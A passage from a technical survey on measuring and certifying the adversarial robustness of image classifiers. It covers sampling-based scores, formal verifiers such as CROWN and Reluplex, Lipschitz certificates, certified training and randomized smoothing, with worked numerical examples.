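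Even at this length, most noise fails. The perpendicular part then has a standard deviation of $r$, and it exceeds $r$ in the right direction only about 16% of the time. Shorter noise does much worse:

| Length of the noise | Share of random changes that cross the boundary |
|---|---|
| $55r$ | 16% |
| $18r$ | 0.1% |
| $10r$ | about 15 in a billion |
| below $r$ | none |

The second row corresponds to PROVERO's threshold of 0.001. For a linear classifier, adversarial hardness in $\ell_2$ would be about 18 times the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10 images and about 126 times on ImageNet images with 150,528 coordinates. Under $\ell_\infty$, if every pixel has equal weight, uniform noise on CIFAR-10 images needs a range about 96 times the adversarial distance before its typical effect on the score is enough to reach the boundary.

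For linear classifiers, this factor is the same for every input, so $r(x)$ can be calculated from the rate of random mistakes. With curved boundaries, $r(x)$ and the rate of random mistakes can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose classifier A has a flat boundary at distance 1, and classifier B has a flat boundary at distance 2 plus a thin needle of misclassified inputs whose tip is at distance 0.5. Random noise almost never hits the needle, so B looks more robust by any measure of the density of misclassified inputs. But an attacker who finds the needle can make B misclassify the input with a change half as large as A requires.

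The share of misclassified neighbours is the right measure when errors come from chance, such as sensor noise, provided the random changes resemble that noise. It also matters for randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote among noisy copies of it. A low share gives no assurance against an attacker who can search for the misclassified neighbours.

### GREAT Score and scores from internal features

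The local quantity that *GREAT Score* averages over generated images uses the classifier's outputs after scaling them to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\left\{f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x),\; 0\right\}$$

An image's score is the classifier's output for the true class minus its highest output for any other class, multiplied by about 1.25, or 0 if the image is misclassified. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no gradients or attacks. Each score lies between 0 and 1.25, so by a standard inequality, about 1,160 independent images are enough to estimate the average score over the generator's images to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

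This guarantee applies to the average of the local quantity. Using that average to draw conclusions about adversarial distance on real data also requires that the generator imitate the data well and that the local quantity be a lower bound on $r(x)$. The factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ makes the local quantity a lower bound if the classifier's outputs are averages over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, because averaging limits how fast the outputs can change. An ordinary classifier has no such limit, so the local quantity can exceed the distance. For the linear classifier from the start, the point (1, 0.75) has a score of 1 and a distance of 0.2. If a logistic function turns that score into probabilities, the true class leads by 0.46 and the local quantity is 0.58, almost three times the distance. Multiplying the classifier's score by 10 raises the local quantity to 1.25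 without moving the boundary.

*GREAT Score* reports that its ranking correlates highly with RobustBench's attack-based ranking and takes much less computation. This supports using the score for quick comparisons among networks like those on the RobustBench leaderboard, but a correlation between rankings can't show that the score is a lower bound.

*ROBY* (2020) and *RDI* (2025) are scores computed from a network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a class. Both rate a network as more robust if the features of each class cluster tightly relative to the distance between classes. They are fast because they need no attacks. But neither score limits how far the features can move when the input changes slightly. For example, if the linear classifier's score passes through a very steep function, the result is close to 1 or −1 for nearly every input. The two classes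 then form nearly perfect clusters, but the input (1, 0.75) is still only 0.2 from the boundary.

### Guarantees for inputs outside the sample

Sampling can also extend local results to new inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses an oracle, which can be any method that assigns a robustness distance to an input. The paper applies the oracle to a large random sample and derives a statement about all inputs from the same distribution.

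The statement depends on the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its predicted class. Let $\rho$ be a distance and $\kappa$ a confidence level. If no input in the sample has confidence of at least $\kappa$ and an oracle distance below $\rho$, then

$$P\big(\text{oracle distance} < \rho \;\big|\; \text{confidence} \ge \kappa\big) < \frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small probability, not a perturbation size. The statement applies only if at least a fraction $p_{\min}$ of inputs reaches confidence $\kappa$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of sample, the statement holds for every $\rho$ and every $\kappa$ up to a limit set by the sample.

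The proof plots each input as a point in a plane, with its confidence and its oracle distance as coordinates. The counterexamples for a given $\rho$ and $\kappa$ fill one corner of this plane. With high probability, a large enough sample contains a point from every such corner that has probability $\epsilon$ or more, so any corner without a sampled point has probability below $\epsilon$. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, because the argument uses only the two coordinates.

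Blohm and colleagues used two settings, both with $\delta = 0.01$:

| $\epsilon$ | $p_{\min}$ | Bound on the share of confident inputs below $\rho$ | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 989,534 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 5% | 31,635 |

Checking a single corner chosen in advance would take only about 46,000 samples at $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Most of the extra samples are needed because the guarantee covers all distances and confidence levels at once.

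The meaning of the guarantee depends on the oracle. With PGD, the oracle distance is the size of a successful attack, so the guarantee is about how often PGD would find a mistake closer than $\rho$, and a better attack might find more. With auto_LiRPA, a verifier that proves lower bounds, the guarantee applies to the true distance at which the prediction changes. Blohm and colleagues used auto_LiRPA only on MNIST networks, the larger of which had about 1.7 million parameters and took about four hours per run. With PGD, they were able to test a CIFAR-10 network with 9.5 million parameters. In both cases, the guarantee is about whether predictions stay the same, not whether they are correct, and it allows a small share of exceptions without identifying them. An attacker who can choose which image to alter could look for those exceptions.

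The sample must also consist of independent draws from the real data distribution. Blohm and colleagues didn't have enough images, so they added Gaussian noise to validation images. They prove a version of the theorem for samples from a different distribution, with the bound $(\epsilon + \Lambda)/(p_{\min} - \Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event). In the stricter setting, this bound reaches 100% once $\Lambda$ is about 0.005. They didn't measure $\Lambda$, and the distribution of noisy copies could easily differ from that of new images by more than this.

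The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from test images. In 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks, the results on 10,000 unseen images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 runs violated it, and Blohm and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between particular validation sets and the test data caused most of these violations. Without the affected groups of runs, they count 5 violations in 180 runs, or 2.8%, compared with the 1% that $\delta$ allows.

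## What a formal proof establishes for one input

A verifier covers every allowed change to an input at once, even though there are infinitely many. Testing a sample of those changes can miss a small region where the classifier is wrong, however large the sample.

### The query and its three outcomes

A verifier takes a classifier, an input $x$ and a size $\epsilon$. If the classifier puts $x$ in class $y$ because $f_y$ is its highest score, the prediction is safe when

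$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \min_{j \neq y}\; \big(f_y(x+\delta) - f_j(x+\delta)\big) > 0$$

There are three possible outcomes:

- Proved: the verifier shows that the minimum is above zero. For a correctly classified input, $\epsilon$ is then a lower bound on $r(x)$.
- Counterexample: the verifier finds a change that alters the prediction, which gives an upper bound on $r(x)$.
- Undecided: the verifier runs out of time, or its estimate of the minimum is too loose to settle the question. This gives no bound in either direction.

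Some papers report these results as "SAT" (satisfiable) or "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), the terms logic solvers use. The solver looks for an input that violates the claim, so "SAT" means that it found a counterexample and "UNSAT" means that the claim is proved.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) calls a proof method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Many verifiers analyse a simplified model of the network, and a counterexample to the model may not fool the network itself. The verifier therefore has to run the real network on the counterexample and, if the prediction hasn't changed, refine the model and try again. Soundness assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can make a method unsound in practice.

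### A network small enough to verify by hand

A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one score, which answers "positive" if the score is above zero:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$$

At the input (1, 0), both units return 1 and the score is 0.5. If neither coordinate changes by more than 0.5, $a+b$ and $a-b$ can't become negative, so both units return their inputs and the score is $(a+b) - (a-b) + 0.5 = 2b + 0.5$. The score reaches zero at $b = -0.25$, so the adversarial distance in $\ell_\infty$ is 0.25.

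Interval bound propagation, the verification method that requires the least computation, finds lower and upper bounds for each unit, one layer at a time. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $b$ between −0.2 and 0.2, so $a+b$, $a-b$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ all lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The resulting lower bound on the score is 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.5 = −0.3, which leaves the query undecided even though the true minimum is 0.1.

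$h_1$ and $h_2$ can't take those two values together, because $h_1$ is smallest only when $a$ falls to 0.8 and $h_2$ is largest only when $a$ rises to 1.2. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each unit, so it ignores that both depend on $a$. In general, its lower bound here is $0.5 - 4\epsilon$, which proves robustness only for $\epsilon$ below 0.125, half the true distance.

Linear bounds fix this by keeping each unit written in terms of the original inputs until the last step. The two occurrences of $a$ then cancel, leaving $s = 2b + 0.5 \ge 0.5 - 2\epsilon$. This bound is exact and proves robustness for every $\epsilon$ below 0.25.

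### When a ReLU can switch

Linear bounds are exact at (1, 0) because neither ReLU switches between returning its input and returning 0. A ReLU that can switch within the region is called unstable, and no straight line matches it exactly.

For example, take the same network at (0.6, 0.2) with $\epsilon = 0.4$. Here $a$ lies between 0.2 and 1, and $b$ between −0.2 and 0.6. The sum $a+b$ is never negative, but $a-b$ ranges from −0.4 to 1.2, so $h_2$ is unstable. Linear relaxation replaces $h_2$ with an upper and a lower line. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range:

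$$h_2 \le 0.75(a-b) + 0.3$$

Substituting this into the score gives $s \ge 0.25a + 1.75b + 0.2$, which is lowest at (0.2, −0.2), where it equals −0.1. The network's actual score at that point is 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the point is not a counterexample. The bound is negative there because the relaxation uses 0.6 for $h_2$ instead of its true value, 0.4.

CROWN and its successors compute such bounds for large networks by working backwards from the output to the input. For the lower line, they can use any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, since none of these lines rises above the ReLU. The choice of slope can determine whether a proof succeeds. At (0.2, −0.1) with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a slope of 0 for $h_1$ gives a lower bound of exactly 0 on the score, but the proof needs a positive bound. A slope of 1 gives 0.1, which is enough. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient steps to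 tighten the bound.

Mixed-integer programming describes an unstable ReLU exactly by adding a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. For $h_2$ at (0.6, 0.2), the constraints are

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge a-b, \quad h_2 \le 1.2\,d, \quad h_2 \le (a-b) + 0.4(1-d)$$

If $d = 1$, the constraints force $h_2 = a-b$, and if $d = 0$, they force $h_2 = 0$. A solver that minimises the score under them finds the true minimum, 0.1. If $d$ could take fractional values, $d = 0.5$ would allow $h_2 = 0.6$ at (0.2, −0.2), which is the same error as in the linear relaxation.

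Branch-and-bound gets the exact answer by splitting the query into cases. If $h_2$ is active, the score is $2b + 0.5$, which is at least 0.1. If $h_2$ is inactive, the score is $a + b + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5. Both cases are safe, which proves the claim.

| Method | Lower bound on the score at (0.6, 0.2), $\epsilon = 0.4$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.7 | undecided |
| Linear relaxation | −0.1 | undecided |
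| Mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound | 0.1 | proved |

A network with many unstable ReLUs may need many splits, and each split can double the number of cases. Good linear bounds reduce this work because a verifier can discard a case once its lower bound is above zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe combining splitting with linear bounds as the standard design of current verifiers. The best known verifier, α,β-CROWN, has repeatedly won the field's annual competition. The β stands for extra variables that add each case's condition, such as $a-b \ge 0$, to the linear bound.

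### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and output. Searching for a counterexample in an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a problem of this kind.

Membership in NP is the easy half of the proof, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. For the other half, Katz and colleagues show how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can compute a clause:

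$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y - z)$$

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A negated statement becomes $1 - x$. The network outputs the sum of the clause values, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Further ReLUs can force each input to be 0 or 1, for example by requiring $|x - \tfrac12| = \tfrac12$ for inputs between 0 and 1. A method that could quickly settle every query about every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no such method is known.

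The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular query is hard. For instance, verifying the example network at (1, 0) requires no splits. The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, which can be fast because they may return "undecided". But it suggests that proving robustness can be harder than checking a counterexample, because there is no known general way to give a short, easily checked proof that a network has no counterexample.

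Katz and colleagues' experiments show how far practice can differ from the worst case. They tested 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allows $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Their verifier, Reluplex, starts by assigning every unit a value, even if some values break the ReLU rule, and then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Reluplex delays splitting because a general-purpose logic solver may end up trying every combination. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex is a form of branch-and-bound that doesn't prioritise any of its cases.

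One property was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and certain other conditions hold. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks, averaging about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. But Reluplex failed to finish on 4 of the 45 networks for another property, and on the only network tested for a third property.

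General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simpler queries, each with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. Two logic solvers solved none, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and timed out on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split cases. These results are for 2017 software, but they show that the choice of method can matter more than the theoretical worst case.

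### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

A single query tests one $\epsilon$. A verifier can find a certified radius by binary search, trying a larger $\epsilon$ after a proof and a smaller one otherwise.

For the example network at (1, 0), suppose the search starts between 0 and 0.6. A complete verifier finds a counterexample within radius 0.3, proves robustness at 0.15 and 0.225, finds another counterexample within 0.2625, and proves robustness at 0.24375. After these five queries, the distance to misclassification must lie between 0.24375 and 0.2625. If the search uses interval bounds instead, it is inconclusive at 0.3 and 0.15, proves robustness at 0.075 and 0.1125, and is inconclusive at 0.13125. The certified radius is then 0.1125, and further queries can't raise it above 0.125.

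Katz and colleagues tested five inputs of one aircraft network at five sizes, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Two of the inputs gave these results:

| $\epsilon$ | First input | Fifth input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proved in 57 s | proved in 6 s |
| 0.025 | proved in 609 s | proved in 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample in 24 s | proved in 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample in 239 s | proved in 4,344 s |
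| 0.1 | counterexample in 135 s | proved in 14,560 s |

The first input's distance lies between 0.025 and 0.05, while the fifth input's is above 0.1. For the fifth input, each larger $\epsilon$ took longer to prove, and the largest took about four hours. A larger region usually contains more unstable ReLUs, so the queries that would prove the most robustness tend to take the longest.

When a complete verifier can finish these searches, a researcher can compute a score for the whole classifier without relying on attacks. Kielhöfer and colleagues did this in their MNIST experiment for 1,000 distances per network. The average over those inputs is then accurate to within the precision of the search.

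### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

The methods above analyse the network again for each input. A known Lipschitz constant instead gives a certificate for each input after a single run of the network. CLEVER could only estimate the local constant its formula required, but some networks have a proven constant for the whole input space.

Suppose the network's vector of class scores changes by at most $L$ times the $\ell_2$ size of any change to the input. Brau and colleagues give the following certified radius:

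$$\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The numerator is the margin, the top score's lead over the runner-up. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because a change of length 1 in the score vector can lower the top score by $1/\sqrt{2}$ and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which reduces the lead by $\sqrt{2}$. With a single score, as for the earlier linear classifier, the radius is the score's absolute value divided by its Lipschitz constant.

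The example network has two layers of weights, and each can multiply the $\ell_2$ size of a change in its input by at most $\sqrt{2}$. A ReLU never increases that size, so the product of the layers' constants is 2. At (1, 0) the certificate is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is exactly the $\ell_2$ distance to misclassification.

The product is usually much too large because different layers stretch different directions. For example, a layer might double $a$ and halve $b$, and the next layer might halve $a$ and double $b$. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. This can't happen if every layer's weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning it preserves the length of every vector. The first layer of the example network is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$.

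Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train networks whose layers have a constant of about 1:

- A penalty in the training loss, $\|W^{\top}W - I\|^2$, pushes each weight matrix $W$ towards an orthogonal one. In practice the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, so $L$ may exceed 1.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into suitable weights. The matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^{\top}$ is orthogonal for any square matrix $\theta$, and for two coordinates it is a rotation. Training changes $\theta$ freely, and the constraint always holds.
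- The training algorithm itself moves only among orthogonal matrices. Each step first removes the part of the gradient that would break the constraint, then moves along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Training has to enlarge the margins as well as keep $L$ small, because a network with small margins still has tiny certified radii. One way is to use a loss that is positive whenever the margin is below $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. Since $L$ is fixed, training can't reduce this loss just by multiplying all the scores by 10. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

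The constraint also limits which functions a network can represent. ReLU networks with these weight limits cannot easily represent even the absolute value $|x|$ without flattening it somewhere, although shortcut connections between layers solve this for networks with a single output. Demanding larger margins tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. More training data helps, and Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the data raised certified accuracy by about 5%. The standard attention layer, used in most language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unrestricted input space. Modified versions have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

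A Lipschitz certificate can be smaller than the adversarial distance, because the score may fall more slowly than $L$ allows on the way to the boundary. Signed distance classifiers are designed to remove this gap. Their score changes at a rate of exactly 1 near the boundary, so that its absolute value equals the distance to the boundary.

### Certified training

A verifier's success depends on how a network computes its scores, as well as on how robust the network is. Near (1, 0), the example network's score is $2b + 0.5$. A single unit can compute the same score as $\text{ReLU}(2b + 1) - 0.5$. The adversarial distance is 0.25 in both versions, but interval bounds now give a lower bound of $0.5 - 2\epsilon$ on the score, which proves robustness up to the full 0.25. The intervals stay narrow because the new version has no large terms that cancel each other.

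Certified training encourages networks of the second kind. Ordinary training reduces the loss on the original input, and adversarial training reduces it on an attacked input. Certified training instead uses the worst score that the interval bounds allow. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ at (1, 0), the three scores and their logistic losses are:

| Training method | Score used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.474 |
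| Adversarial, if the attack finds the worst change | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Certified, with interval bounds | 0.1 | 0.644 |

The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the intervals give an upper bound. Training can reduce the upper bound by making the network more robust or by narrowing its intervals, and both changes make the network easier to verify.

Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. A network may fit the data well by using large weights that cancel each other out, but certified training penalises these weights even where they do no harm. Adversarially trained networks tend to keep more of their accuracy and resist attacks well, but Melis and colleagues note that they are hard to verify.

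Training with tighter linear bounds gives worse results than training with crude intervals. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that the tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. They also cite a finding that interval training produces networks whose intervals stay tight from layer to layer, which training with other bounds doesn't do.

The most successful recent methods combine an attacked loss with an interval loss. Melis and colleagues' version, AD-CERT, also uses a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. One loss term trains the new network to match the teacher's class probabilities even when its own input has been attacked, and a second term reduces the interval loss. Under the same conditions, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was up to 5.40 percentage points higher than that of a method that copied the teacher's internal features. The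 combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

### Proofs about the whole input space

A certificate for one input doesn't show that the classifier is robust at other inputs. No classifier is robust at every input unless it is constant, because any other classifier gives different classes to some pair of inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other. In the example network, (1, −0.249) and (1, −0.251) are 0.002 apart and get different classes.

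One way around this is to limit how much the scores can change instead of requiring the class to stay the same. Katz and colleagues did this by giving Reluplex two copies of a network with nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and covers a much larger region than a local query, so they succeeded only on small networks.

Another approach is to leave out inputs on which the network isn't confident. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires that if the network is confident about an input, every input within $\epsilon$ gets the same class. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system rejects any answer with less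 than 80% confidence, it will reject the wrong answer, so the error does no harm. Their symmetric version therefore forbids a change of class only when the network is confident about both inputs.

Applying a logistic function to the example network's score gives a confidence, so the two definitions can be compared. Confidence exceeds a 75% threshold when the score is above 1.10 or below −1.10. An $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ can move the score by at most $2\epsilon$. The 2024 definition therefore holds for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.55, where a score of 1.10 can fall to zero. The symmetric definition holds up to about 1.10, because the score must change twice as much to reach the confidence threshold for the other class.

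Like the difficulty-weighted score, both limits depend on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying the network's scores by 10 would reduce the limits to 0.055 and 0.11. The symmetric version is useful only if the system rejects low-confidence answers.

These properties are harder to verify than local robustness because they concern every pair of nearby inputs. Analysing the two inputs separately ignores the fact that they are close. If $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, interval bounds put the example network's score between −0.5 and 2.5, so these bounds allow two scores to differ by 3 whatever $\epsilon$ is. Tracking the difference directly gives a much tighter bound. If each coordinate differs by at most 0.1, then $a+b$ and $a-b$ each differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so the scores differ by at most 0.4, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

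Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, tracks both inputs and their difference using zonotopes, sets of points described by a centre plus adjustable terms. For a coordinate between 0 and 1 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it writes the pair as

$$0.5 + 0.45u + 0.05v \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 + 0.45u + 0.05w$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ each range from −1 to 1. The shared term $u$ moves both values together, while $v$ and $w$ let them differ by up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues prove that this describes exactly the allowed pairs. Simpler descriptions either missed some pairs or included values outside the range.

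The networks in these studies are small. The 2024 method could handle only two to five output classes, because its approximation of the confidence function gets worse as classes are added. According to Athavale and colleagues, earlier work on confidence-based robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe scales to networks with 500 ReLUs in a wide layer or six layers of 50, and to inputs with up to 561 coordinates. Local verifiers, by comparison, can handle thousands of units. Exact global verification doesn't scale to large networks, so Blohm and colleagues bound the probability that a confident input from the data distribution is not robust.

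### Verifying many inputs together

Researchers usually verify each input in a test set separately and report the share that is robust. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reduces the computation needed by proving several inputs robust at once.

On the example network, one proof can cover both (1, 0) and (2, 0) with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Both ReLUs are active throughout the region $0.8 \le a \le 2.2$, $|b| \le 0.2$, so the score is $2b + 0.5$, which is at least 0.1. The proof also covers every point between the two inputs, including those farther than $\epsilon$ from both. It still succeeds here, but on real images the classifier could misclassify some of those extra points, which would make a joint proof fail. Even the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in $\ell_\infty$, much more than a typical $\epsilon$.

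Their verifier, BaVerLy, therefore combines the inputs only inside the network, where images of the same class tend to look more alike:

1. It groups inputs that have the same predicted class and activate similar sets of ReLUs.
2. It analyses each input's region separately up to a chosen layer.
3. It merges the regions there and verifies the remaining layers once, using mixed-integer programming.
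4. If the joint proof succeeds, every input in the group is robust. Otherwise BaVerLy picks out an input that may not be robust, checks it alone and continues with the rest.

Verifying a larger group of inputs together saves more work when it succeeds but is more likely to fail, and merging dissimilar inputs can create more unstable ReLUs. BaVerLy learns a good group size as it runs by trying different sizes and favouring those that have saved the most time.

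On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying inputs one by one, and at best 4.1 times as fast, cutting the total time from 24 hours to 6. BaVerLy is also complete, which matters when comparing classifiers. An incomplete verifier may prove more inputs robust for one network only because that network is easier to analyse, as with the two versions of the example network. A complete verifier gives the exact robust accuracy on the test set if it finishes every query, but the time it needs can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

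## What randomized smoothing certifies

Complete verifiers are too slow for large networks, and useful Lipschitz certificates usually require special training. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs an existing network on each copy and returns the most common prediction. Certifying this result requires only the network's predictions, so the network can have any size or design.

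### Why Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 radius

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced smoothing as a defence with a proven guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then derived the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. If $f$ is the original network, or base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

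The noise $\eta$ is independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top class has probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $p = 0.99$, this value is 2.326, so the radius is 1.16 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

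To prove this, suppose an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies then form a cloud centred on $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. All we know about $f$ is that its other answers take up at most $1-p$ of the old cloud. The proof finds the base classifier that would lose the most votes under this restriction:

1. The density of the new cloud relative to the old one depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it increases with that distance.
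2. The worst base classifier therefore puts its other answers as far along $\delta$ as possible, so that they take up little of the old cloud and much of the new one. Its boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to $\delta$. (This step follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.)
3. The other answers have probability $1-p$ in the old cloud if the plane lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
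4. Moving the cloud towards the plane by $\|\delta\|_2$ leaves the top class with probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. This is above one half whenever $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

In the example, a change of size 1 leaves the top class with at least $\Phi(2.326 - 2)$, or 63%, of the votes. At size 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

The certified radius is exact for linear classifiers because the worst case is itself a linear classifier. For example, the point (1, 0.75) lies 0.2 from the boundary of the linear classifier in the first section. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ leaves its class unchanged with probability $\Phi(0.4)$, or 65.5%, and the formula converts this back to 0.2. A smoothed deep network's adversarial distance may be larger than its certified radius, but Cohen and colleagues prove that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about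 the base classifier than its vote shares.

If no other class has a probability above $q$, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$. Setting $q = 1-p$, the worst case, gives the simpler formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-probability formula can certify an input even when its top class gets less than half the votes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, the radius is 0.26, while the simpler formula certifies nothing.

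Gaussian smoothing gives much weaker guarantees for $\ell_\infty$ changes. On CIFAR-10 images, an $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ can have an $\ell_2$ size of up to about $55\epsilon$. An $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to 0.021, or about five of the 255 brightness levels.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it:

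1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input and select the most common class.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p$ that has a probability of at most $\alpha = 0.001$ of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh copies are necessary because a class may win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overestimate its probability. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for matching images), uses the same two-stage procedure.

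The usual lower bound on $p$ is Clopper–Pearson, which rules out every value of $p$ that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one with probability $\alpha$ or less. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.989, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 1.145, compared with 1.163 if the observed proportion of 0.99 were used as $p$.

If all $n$ copies agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a class with that probability would win every vote with probability $\alpha$. The number of samples therefore limits the radius, even for a network that gives the same answer everywhere:

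| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

For example, the point (3, 4) is at distance 4 from the linear classifier's boundary, but with 100,000 samples the certified radius can be at most 1.91.

Increasing $\sigma$ raises this limit but makes the image harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean ones may not recognize noisy copies. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, the figures were 44% on unaltered images and 12% at a radius of 3. (Their summary table also lists a certified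 accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2 for $\sigma = 0.5$. This must be a mistake, because the largest possible radius for that noise level is 1.91.)

Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A prediction without a radius needs fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The prediction procedure abstains if the vote counts for the top two classes are too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to a point just inside its certified radius where the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier's ideal answer doesn't change, but the procedure will often abstain.

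### What the certificate covers

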